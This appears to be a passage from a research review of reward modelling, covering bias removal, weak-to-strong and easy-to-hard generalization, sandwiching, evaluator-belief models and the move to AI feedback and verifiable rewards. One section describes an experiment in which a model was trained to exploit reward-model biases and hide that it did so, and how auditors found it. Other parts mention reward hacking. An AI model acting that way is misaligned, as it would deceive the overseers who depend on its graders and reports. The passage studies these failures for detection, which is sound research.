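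Some developers avoid having to name features by having the reward model score named qualities from the start. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) presents ArmoRM, which scores each quality separately and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Safety gets a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when it poses a maths problem. Most of the quality scores rose with response length, so the designers subtracted a penalty for verbosity.

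Even explicit weights can mislead. If safety has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, but two answers are equally safe, helpfulness alone decides which one scores higher. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) therefore measures how much each part of such a model contributes to the difference between two answers' scores.

### Which biases can developers remove?

Finding a bias inside a reward model sometimes makes it easy to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. To isolate length, they took short and long versions of correct answers to school maths problems and averaged the difference in the model's internal state between the two. They then subtracted that component from the internal state for every new answer before scoring it.

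The procedure worked for biases involving length, the order of answer options, and expressions of doubt. The bias against doubt was serious, since starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing all three biases together reduced accuracy on a standard benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length results also showed that developers of several newer models had overcorrected the preference for long answers, so the models now favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones.

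The same treatment did not work well for flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions where the reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting the agreement component also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement with the user and correctness apparently overlap inside the reward model, perhaps because users are often correct.

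### A model trained to please its graders

In March 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise that looked beyond reward models to the policies they might produce. By Anthropic's account, researchers trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 such biases. Four human teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The fourth failed despite tens of hours of work.

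The exercise illustrates the reward-result gap. Anthropic later repeated the training on an open Llama model and found that the model had acquired a general objective of doing what reward models rate highly, which it also pursued in situations unlike its training. An inspector with a perfect list of the reward models' biases would have known what the policy might exploit, but would still have had to examine the policy to learn that it aimed to exploit them.

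Auditors have since automated much of this work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator won the same challenge in 42% of attempts. In one attempt, it used the model's internal features to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by questioning the model. Kocher and colleagues compared a trained model with its original version on unrelated text and listed the words that training had made more likely. In tests on models with implanted biases, this method pointed to more than a third of the implanted biases without any targeted questions.

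Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator different tools to find them. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the models' internals, by having another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal state raised the average identification rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess.

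In one case, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16, while two of the tools without internal access reached 15. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often misused what the tools gave it, so a better investigator might get more from them. For now, the results do not support the idea that looking inside a model is the surest way to find what ordinary questioning misses. Outsiders often cannot look inside anyway. As Nadaf points out, the reward models that leading companies use in training are closed to them.

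### Can inspection find errors that no evaluator would recognise?

Most methods for finding biases rely on a person to decide what counts as one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's choices and tests each by editing the answers, but it treats an explanation as a possible bias only where the reward model disagreed with a human, so it discards cases where the human made the same mistake. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the final weights to reduce the effect of attributes that users define beforehand, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five stylistic biases, chosen because earlier work had reported them or the researchers' own tests had found them. All of these methods would still run if evaluators fell behind the AI they judge, but they would target mistakes that people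 had learned to recognize before then.

A more hopeful argument is that people can often recognise a bad reason even when they can't recognise a bad answer. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the Atari game Seaquest depended mainly on the score counter at the top of the screen. People can see that this is a mistake even if they play Seaquest badly. Likewise, someone who can't tell which of two proofs is valid can still object if the reward model's score rises with the number of citations. Inspecting the model's reasons would catch some evaluator error as well as fitting error, because evaluators can show a preference across thousands of choices that they wouldn't defend if they saw it written down.

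Other checks require even less judgment. Two answers that differ only in wording or order should get about the same score, and a person can confirm that they are equivalent without knowing whether either is right. Two reward models trained on identical labels should agree, and where they don't, at least one has learned something that didn't come from the labels. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, and a reader would be unlikely to notice them in any one answer, but statistical analysis detected them without anyone grading the answers.

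The errors these methods miss are the ones most likely to matter for superhuman work. Suppose all the evaluators share a subtle misconception about experimental design, and the reward model learns it. Its scores would be consistent across rewordings, and every reward model fitted to the labels would agree. A sparse autoencoder might produce a feature that responds to the flawed designs, but the people naming it would call it "good experimental design" because they believe the designs are good. No method described here would find this error without independent evidence of which designs work. At best, Huo and colleagues' filter could flag an answer as unlike anything in the known groups, and people would still have to work out why.

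Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached it, even though being able to read them makes the model seem easier to inspect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a reward model that sees only a policy's text cannot tell real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards, and a person reading the reward model's own text has the same problem. *Judging the Justification* (2026) also points out that reward models that reason in text can reach the right verdict by flawed reasoning.

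These models choose a word instead of calculating a score, so methods that depend on a single final set of weights don't transfer to them directly. Tests that alter the input still work, and they can also check the written reasons. If adding a phrase of doubt to an answer reverses the verdict, but the reasons never mention doubt, the explanation has left out something that decided the result.

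## Do reward models trained where people can judge work where people cannot?

A reward model can in principle judge better than the people who trained it, because their careless mistakes average out over many comparisons. When the work is too hard for people to judge, their mistakes are more of a problem, because those mistakes tend to follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

Much of the case for present research depends on whether reward models learn those patterns or learn the standard people were trying to apply. If a reward model fitted to work that people understand also scores work they don't understand correctly, today's comparisons and training methods will stay useful long after evaluators can no longer judge the work themselves. If it doesn't, they will stay useful only in combination with better evaluators. Researchers have tested this by training models on unreliable labels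 for hard tasks, and by training them on reliable labels for easy tasks and testing them on hard ones.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

An experiment on superhuman work would have no answer key. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this by putting a small language model in the evaluator's place. The team, part of OpenAI's Superalignment programme, first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than the labels it learned from, and the team measured it as the performance gap recovered:

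(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 70% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

A student can outdo its teacher because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires, and the labels only have to indicate which task it is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by training on the labels of a teacher that is right 70% of the time. If the student can answer 60 out of 100 questions, including 20 that the teacher gets wrong, the two models together can answer 90, which leaves room for the student to rise above 70. If the teacher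 can already answer all 60 of the student's questions, the student has no knowledge to add.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisor and the ceiling model. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If a supervisor agreed with the human raters 65% of the time and the ceiling model 75%, a student with 10% recovery would reach 66%.

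The team tried several remedies. One added a term in training that favours confident answers from the student even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another passed the labels up through models of intermediate size, so that each model supervised one only somewhat larger than itself. This resembles, in simpler form, the step-by-step plan behind recursive reward modeling. It helped on chess, helped slightly on the language tasks in early trials, and did not help with reward models.

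Training the student first on the text of the compared answers, without showing which ones people preferred, did help reward models. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this brought recovery to 30–40%. The timing mattered because students with much weaker supervisors improved at first, then got worse as they began to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, even before finishing one pass through the data. But the team found the best moment by checking against the true labels, which developers supervising superhuman work would not have.

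Burns and colleagues list as an open question why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks, and it remains unexplained. One plausible reason is that the "correct" labels were human choices. A language model may have learned from pretraining whether a sentence is grammatical or a scientific statement is true, but it is unlikely to have learned how ChatGPT's raters in particular tend to choose. If so, the 10% figure partly reflects the student's failure to reproduce those choices, and is weaker evidence about its ability to recognise a better answer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations for the low score.

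Two other features of the set-up probably make the results look better than they should. First, large language models aren't trained to predict what small ones will say, and in these experiments the larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less often than the smaller ones did. A future model will have had a great deal of practice at predicting people, so it may easily learn what an evaluator would say instead of what is true. Second, pretraining text contains many human answers to tasks like the ones in the study, but it might contain no superhuman knowledge. A small test on images provides some evidence against the second concern. An old image classifier supervised a stronger model that had never seen a label in pretraining, and the student still performed much better than the classifier.

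### Recent results on reward models

Weak-to-strong experiments need no human participants and can be scored automatically, so they are quick to repeat, and AI agents now do this kind of research too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that alignment improved more when the weak model was close in size to the strong one. Gains were larger when both models had 7 billion parameters than when the weak model had 1.5 billion and the strong one had 7 billion. That is discouraging if the gap between people and AI keeps widening, although larger strong models also made better use of the weak model's preferences.

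Le, Cao and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). They used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to supervise reward models with 8 billion, on three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences. They then tested each reward model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind, which had different prompts, answer styles and labeling methods.

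With plain training, the reward models built on Meta's Llama recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling model on their own datasets, far more than the 10% of 2023. But the reported gains imply that no ceiling model was more than about five points better than its supervisor, and with models from the Qwen family the difference was often below one point. In one Qwen case, a gain of 1.72 points counts as recovering 661.5% of the gap, because the ceiling was only a quarter of a point above the supervisor. These small gaps show that a small reward model trained on ordinary preference data is already nearly as accurate as a larger one. Since that leaves little to recover, the high percentages don't show that the problem found in 2023 has gone away.

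The results on unfamiliar datasets are more informative. With plain training, reward models fell short of the ceiling by an average of 1.0 point on their own dataset and 6.4 points on the others. One Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on one new dataset and by only 0.6 on another. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of the 6.4 points to weak supervision, so making every training label correct would have removed less than a fifth of the shortfall.

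That matters for the sceptic's argument, because it means a good part of the difficulty is fitting error, which researchers can work on now with competent evaluators. Le and colleagues propose penalising the student during training for moving its internal state far from that of the original pretrained model, on the theory that narrow training overwrites knowledge that would have carried over. This reduced the share due to weak supervision from 1.15 points to 0.23 but did not reduce the 5.2 points. In one Qwen case the student was still 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset. The study measured accuracy on fixed comparisons, plus a small test of picking the best of four answers, and did not train a policy against these reward models.

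*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on one of the four. The models did well when the training data connected to the comparisons that mattered in the test and produced large differences in score. For superhuman work, people by definition can't reliably make the comparisons that matter, so the training data has to connect to those comparisons through easier ones.

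### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried to make that connection in mathematics, using competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The models could learn from worked solutions and correct answers for levels 1 to 3, but saw only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The main reward models judged each step of a solution separately and were trained to do so only on the easier levels.

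The reward models were useful for choosing among solutions. In weighted voting, a policy attempts a problem many times, the reward model scores each attempt, and the final answer with the highest total score is selected. A 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test this way, using 1,024 attempts per problem. With a plain majority vote, a policy trained on the easy levels reached at most 46.0%, using 256 attempts. Weighted voting also helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones, as easy-to-hard generalization predicts.

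Training a policy against the reward model is a stricter test, and the gains on hard problems were slight. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter policies trained on two datasets. The percentages can be converted to numbers of problems solved, since they imply that the test contained about 262 hard problems.

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% (32 problems) |
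| Easy questions only, rewarded for right answers | 42.0% | 14.1% (37) |
| All questions, with the reward model judging steps | 45.4% | 14.9% (39) |
| Second dataset: before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% (39) |
| Easy questions only, rewarded for right answers | 50.8% | 15.3% (40) |
| All questions, with the reward model judging steps | 53.8% | 16.0% (42) |

On both datasets, the policy trained with the hard questions and the reward model added solved two more hard problems than the one trained only on easy questions with an answer key. Under a different training method, adding the hard questions on the second dataset lowered the hard score from 16.0% to 10.7%, below the policy's starting score. Sun and colleagues rightly stress that their best policy scored 34.0% overall, beating an earlier record of 33.0% set using answers from every level. However, nearly all of the improvement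 over the starting policy came on easy problems.

Mathematics is also a favourable test of this effect. Hard competition problems are largely longer chains of the algebra and arithmetic found in easy ones, so a reward model that has learned to check single steps can still check them in hard problems. Weighted voting needs many attempts to reach exactly the same answer, which does not happen with research proposals or legal advice. The labels on easy problems were reliable and free of human bias. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels, so they used answers to hard problems, though only for that choice.

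A test on programming lacks some of these advantages. Reward models trained on introductory exercises chose one of 16 candidate programs for each harder problem. With 34-billion-parameter models, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with a single attempt to 10.7% with this selection, and the number of competition problems solved rose from none to three out of 100. Programs can also be tested objectively, so this extends the finding only to a closely related field.

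Policies can show the same effect without a reward model. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a language model prompted with third-grade problems did almost as well on college questions as one prompted with college questions. A few third-grade problems can't teach college science, so the model must have known it already and needed only a cue. This suggests that easy labels can work almost as well as hard ones when the pretrained model already has the relevant ability. It gives no reason to expect easy labels to supply an ability, or a standard of judgment, that the model lacks.

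### What did the reward model learn to prefer?

A reward model can also score well on hard tasks after learning the wrong standard. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test data in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* to find out when that happens. In some pairs, the test data was very different from the training data. In others, they designed the test data so that a model that followed instructions would make different choices from one that had learned a similar-looking habit.

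Their reward model, based on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model, did very well on the first kind. After training only on Python programming, it chose the better answer to questions on American history 84% of the time. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones. These results suggest, but do not prove, that it had learned to recognise whether an answer follows the instructions.

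The specially designed tests showed that the reward models had not learned to judge whether answers followed instructions. A typical prompt contained a simple request, an instruction not to answer in capitals, and a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models tended to favour the answer in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instructions asked for wrong ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues noticed that reward models tended to favour whatever text was most predictable to the original language model. Across all the tests, the reward model's choices matched that rule 70% of the time and were correct 66% of the time. Predictable answers are usually good, so tests that were merely unfamiliar did not reveal the fault.

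From the 69 pairs, the researchers chose 15 difficult ones as a benchmark and tried seven training methods. The best method, which used a direction in the model's internal state to separate good answers from bad, still did no better than chance, or barely better, on 6 of the 15. Standard training scored 94% when the training data resembled the test, so high accuracy on familiar data did not reveal failures on unfamiliar data. Larger models did better on the unfamiliar tests but not on the specially designed ones.

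Experiments on small models may help predict where larger ones will fail, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do this research early. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 30-billion model, and even a 3-billion model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74. However, all these models are within one order of magnitude of each other in size. Clymer and colleagues also caution that a model can do all of their tasks by imitating human judgment, and that a reward model used in training has to hold up in the worst case, because training will push the policy to exploit its weakest point.

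### Sandwiching

Small models are convenient substitutes for human evaluators, but they don't make the same mistakes people do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to run the experiment with people. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of medical text, so it could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate them. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways for people to get the best answers a model can give on subjects where it can outperform them.

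To measure success, she suggested sandwiching the model between two groups of people. Experts first train a model to do a task well, which shows what is possible. Then a group who know less than the model try to train it to the same standard, with whatever help researchers can devise but without any data from the experts. For example, non-programmers might supervise a coding model, or people who speak only English might supervise translation into French. Finally, the experts check the result.

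Bowman and co-authors' 2022 study was an early sandwiching experiment, and the later tests by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues on questions of law and surgery also fit the pattern. Burns and colleagues consider their set-up close to sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-experts. None of the experiments with people went as far as Cotra's proposal. They tested assisted judgments one at a time, but did not train a reward model on them and compare it with one trained by experts, which is the comparison that matters for whether reward-model research will last.

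John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the proposal. He argued that people often can't tell a good outcome from one designed to look good, so any project that judges its success entirely by human feedback will select for appearances. He called such projects doomed and possibly harmful, but expected them to produce the most impressive demonstrations and attract the most investment, since investors are human evaluators too. Wen and colleagues later reported that training made wrong answers more convincing, which is an example of what he feared if the finding holds up despite the doubts about that study.

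Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising idea in the proposal because the experts provide a check that isn't used in training. But he gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve it in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress. His evidence was that people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business rarely write as good a contract together as an owner who knows law would write alone. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem with AI and that nobody yet knew how hard it was. She agreed that it might need new concepts, but thought attempting it was a good way to find them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that the owner could in principle study law for a year. That would take too long for one contract, but AI assistance might supply the equivalent of that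 year of study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more interested in the fact that GPT-3 contained medical knowledge that nobody could locate or direct, and he hoped for methods that would look inside the model instead of applying more pressure from outside. But he also saw a use for sandwiching. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, then have people who are harder to fool check whether they had succeeded. He said the system must not be too capable and researchers must not try too many times, or they would select for a system that fools the checkers too. Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work, and that sandwiching had the advantage of making progress easy to recognise.

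They disagreed more about what a success would prove. Cotra assumed that techniques that let non-experts match experts would have a good chance of working beyond the experts' level. Yudkowsky replied that such a result might depend on the AI being unable to model human psychology in detail, on weak optimization, and on circumstances staying the same between training and use. He said that anyone reporting success should list the conditions that held in the experiment. The results from GENIES and from Le and colleagues support him on the need for circumstances to stay the same, since a change of dataset was enough to undo much of what reward models had learned.

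Hubinger worried that people trying to build a useful medical or coding assistant would spend most of their time on engineering specific to that product. He preferred to ask researchers directly for models that report everything they know. Cotra thought that researchers asked for honest models would correct falsehoods they could already spot, and so avoid the hard part, supervising a model that knows more than they do. Hubinger conceded the point and came to think the proposal was a good idea, though he still expected some wasted engineering.

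Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model, so it can be used in fewer fields as models overtake the experts. One commenter suggested simulating non-experts by giving competent people too little time or withholding some of the facts, but someone must still be able to determine the right answer. This is a reason to run such experiments early, while people can still check the answers.

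### Allowing for what evaluators wrongly believe

The methods described so far rely on the reward model not learning the evaluator's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes identifying those mistakes and correcting for them. Its example is the robotic hand that seemed to grasp a ball on video but was only between the ball and the camera. The evaluator's approval was a good judgment of what they thought had happened. If developers knew that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

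To make this exact, the theory describes any behaviour by a list of features, each present to some degree, and assumes that the evaluator places a fixed value on each feature. Then

evaluator's score = sum of (believed strength of feature × its value)

true worth = sum of (actual strength of feature × its value)

The values are the same in both lines. If developers know the beliefs, they can work out the values from the scores and apply them to what really happened.

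Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and denting it. The evaluator watches one video, believes the hand grasped the ball without damaging it, and gives the video 10. In a second video, the evaluator believes the hand grasped the ball and dented it, and gives the video 4. Grasping is therefore worth 10 and denting −6. If the hand in the first video actually hovered without grasping the ball, and dented it on the side away from the camera, that video's true score is −6. Ordinary reward learning would have given the behavior a reward of 10 and trained the policy to repeat it.

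The second video is essential because, if the evaluator never believed that the ball was dented, the scores would be consistent with any value for denting. Lang and Forré work out exactly how much of this uncertainty remains, and prove that it disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything shown, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur. The result also applies to easy-to-hard generalization, because developers may choose to show people only behaviour that they can judge correctly. The easy cases will determine the value of the hard ones if they contain the same features in enough different combinations. Competition mathematics nearly meets this condition, but a kind of harm that appears only in superhuman plans would not.

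The proof assumes that developers know which features the evaluator cares about, what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation, and how strongly each feature is present in what the AI system actually did. If one feature is whether the AI's proof is correct, developers must already know whether it is. The theory also assumes that worth is a weighted sum of the features and, in its main form, that evaluators can give exact scores instead of choosing between two answers.

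Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs so precisely, and prove a more forgiving version. Developers can use a substitute description with different features if it can express every combination of values and feedback that the true description allows, and if it leaves no uncertainty of its own. The substitute meets the first requirement if weighted sums of its features can reproduce the evaluator's own features in a way that matches the evaluator's beliefs. Sparse autoencoders already perform a similar translation on a language model's internal state, so Lang and Forré suggest that a large pretrained model, suitably adapted, might supply the substitute. This proposal is preliminary, and they present no experiments. It would need a model that represents both what happened and what a person watching would think had happened, and a way to check that it does so accurately.

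If the approach works, even comparisons with mistaken labels would be worth keeping, because they would still carry information about what people value, as long as somebody could reconstruct what the evaluators had believed. Most preference datasets record only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Recording what evaluators saw, how long they looked and why they chose would cost more now, but nobody will be able to recover that information later.

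## What happened to earlier results when training moved to AI feedback and automatic checks?

The evaluators in RLHF have already changed once. In 2022, people made nearly all the comparisons used to train reward models. By 2026, AI models and automatic checks did much of the judging, and some kinds of training used no reward model. If the earlier research had depended on human evaluators, we would expect developers to have stopped using it by now. We can partly check whether they have from reports on recent models.

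| Change | What judges the answers | What developers could drop |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A model following written principles | Human comparisons for the qualities that the principles cover |
| Direct preference optimization | Whoever made the comparisons | The separate reward model |
| Verifiable rewards | A program, such as a unit test | Comparisons and reward model, where a program can check answers |
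| Rubrics | A model working through a written checklist | The single learned score |
| Reasoning reward models | A model that writes an analysis before its verdict | The final step that turns an internal state into a number |

### Comparisons without people, and without a reward model

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which recent work on reward models such as *RightDiff* (2026) still cites. They wrote a list of principles and had a language model choose which of two answers fitted them better. They then trained a reward model on these choices and continued as in ordinary RLHF. The language model judged only harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same as with human feedback, but the reward model is now trained to reproduce another model's estimate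 of what people value, including its blind spots.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, kept the comparisons and removed the reward model. It starts from the training signal of ordinary RLHF, the reward minus β × ln(p_new / p_start). For any reward r, the policy that does best on this signal multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The same relation works in reverse, so any policy implies a reward:

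r(answer) = β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between rewards. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made answer A twenty times as likely as it was and answer B half as likely. The implied rewards differ by 0.1 × ln 40, or about 0.37, which gives a 59% probability that the evaluator prefers A. If the evaluator did choose A, the next update widens the gap between the rewards.

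DPO made a whole training recipe unnecessary for many developers, but it still uses comparison data, the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula and a limit on divergence, now set by β in the loss function. It also still overoptimizes, and the policy's implied reward doesn't fully replace a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing answers doesn't explain why language models are poor implicit reward models.

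Developers have since found a way to make comparisons without anyone having to judge them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three stages of training: imitating examples, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. By the second stage, imitating more answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made Olmo worse. But when the developers paired the same answers with deliberately poor ones and labelled the stronger model's as preferred, Olmo improved, because it could still learn from the contrast between them.

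Olmo's data also shows that the questions in an old dataset can remain useful longer than the answers. The developers reused questions from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated in 2023, but replaced the volunteers' answers with new ones from DeepSeek R1.

### Programs as graders

When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a learned judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such programs are appealing because they give the same score every time, cost almost nothing to run, and leave no doubt about what training rewards. *K2-Think* (2025) describes training on nearly 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and says the method avoids much of the complexity and cost of RLHF.

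A common procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* sets out. The policy attempts each problem several times, and every attempt receives

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

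The best-known use of this procedure is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers did not use a neural reward model to train it to reason because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They also gave up on process reward models, which judge each step of a solution and which Sun and colleagues had used to extend judgments from easy mathematics problems to hard ones. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. It also found it inconvenient to keep retraining a reward model that the policy would learn to exploit anyway.

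This is evidence against the lasting value of reward models as components, at least in mathematics and code. It also suggests that research on their failures is still useful, because such research can help developers decide not to use a reward model, and DeepSeek gave overoptimization as its reason for choosing something else.

The KL penalty has had a more mixed history. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, leaves it out, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and only in the final stage. At that coefficient, making an answer twenty times as likely lowers the reward by about 0.003 points, compared with 0.3 in the earlier example. The change makes sense because a unit test, unlike a reward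 model, works equally well on unfamiliar answers.

Even so, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found a different use for the penalty. In small experiments where rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, GRPO without the penalty collapsed, and its error rose during training. The penalty in these experiments kept the policy close to a recent version of itself, not to its starting point, so that it didn't drift too far from the attempts it was learning from. The formula is still used, but the argument that first justified it explains less of its current use.

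Training with verifiable rewards can also undo gains from preference training. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 78.6 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chat answers. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 74.2, and after 2,300 steps 69.1, the same as before DPO. Over the same period, its score rose from 70.7 to 78.1 on a competition mathematics test and from 34.4 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval differ by only a point or so, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. However, the smaller Olmo model did not get worse at chat, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

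### Checklists, and judges that reason first

Many developers now use rubrics for work that no program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of criteria, had a model judge the answer against them, and turned the results into a reward. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that does only the first two gets 8 of the 10 points, which is a reward of 0.8 under simple weighted scoring. Their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than a model trained on an AI judge's overall ratings.

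DeepSeek has gone further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), no longer uses conventional reward models that return a single number, even for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". If this becomes general practice, research tied to the old design, such as tracing a score through the reward model's final layer of weights, will describe models that are no longer widely used. The policy may also make the same errors when judging as when writing, a problem that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes in systems that judge themselves.

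StepFun kept much more of the old design, including comparison data, the Bradley–Terry formula, the correction for length bias and the check for flawed reasoning, but applied it to a new kind of reward model. For tasks without a checkable answer, this model reasons about a new answer and a fixed reference answer, then gives its confidence that the new one would win. The developers convert this into a Bradley–Terry win rate and use it as the reward. They subtract a penalty for length and give no reward to answers with invented citations or overconfident claims. They trained the reward model on preference pairs, using nearly the same penalty for wrong predictions as in 2022. A second model lowers the reward model's own training reward when its verdicts are right for the wrong reasons, which improved results by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark in a short trial.

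Comparisons now also serve as the known answers in verifiable rewards. *S2J* (2025) describes a standard way to train a reasoning reward model: the model reads two answers, reasons in writing, and names the better one, earning 1 if its choice matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't. This makes old datasets useful again, but the check is only as good as the person or model that made the comparison. If evaluators preferred the wrong answer, training rewards the model for finding reasons to agree with them.

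Human comparisons also shape rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model that writes rubrics earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions other work that derives criteria from pairwise comparisons. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives a reason to train a reward model on human choices even when a rubric exists. People and a language model may weigh the same criteria differently from case to case, and the choices record how people weigh them. Researchers are still collecting such data. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which tries to close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics, cites HelpSteer3-Preference, a large open set of human comparisons from 2025.

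Methods of testing reward models have lasted too. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends accuracy tests to long research reports, though the creative-writing experiments with reasoning reward models showed that the model with the better test score can still train the worse policy. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that tests each reward on counterexamples before using it, repairs the faults, and checks every repair against all the cases collected so far. This resembles REFORM's search for a reward model's mistakes, but is applied to graders for AI agents. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still cites the 2022 overoptimization curves. The citation shows that the developers knew of the curves, but it is weak evidence that they used them.

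### Was human feedback about to disappear?

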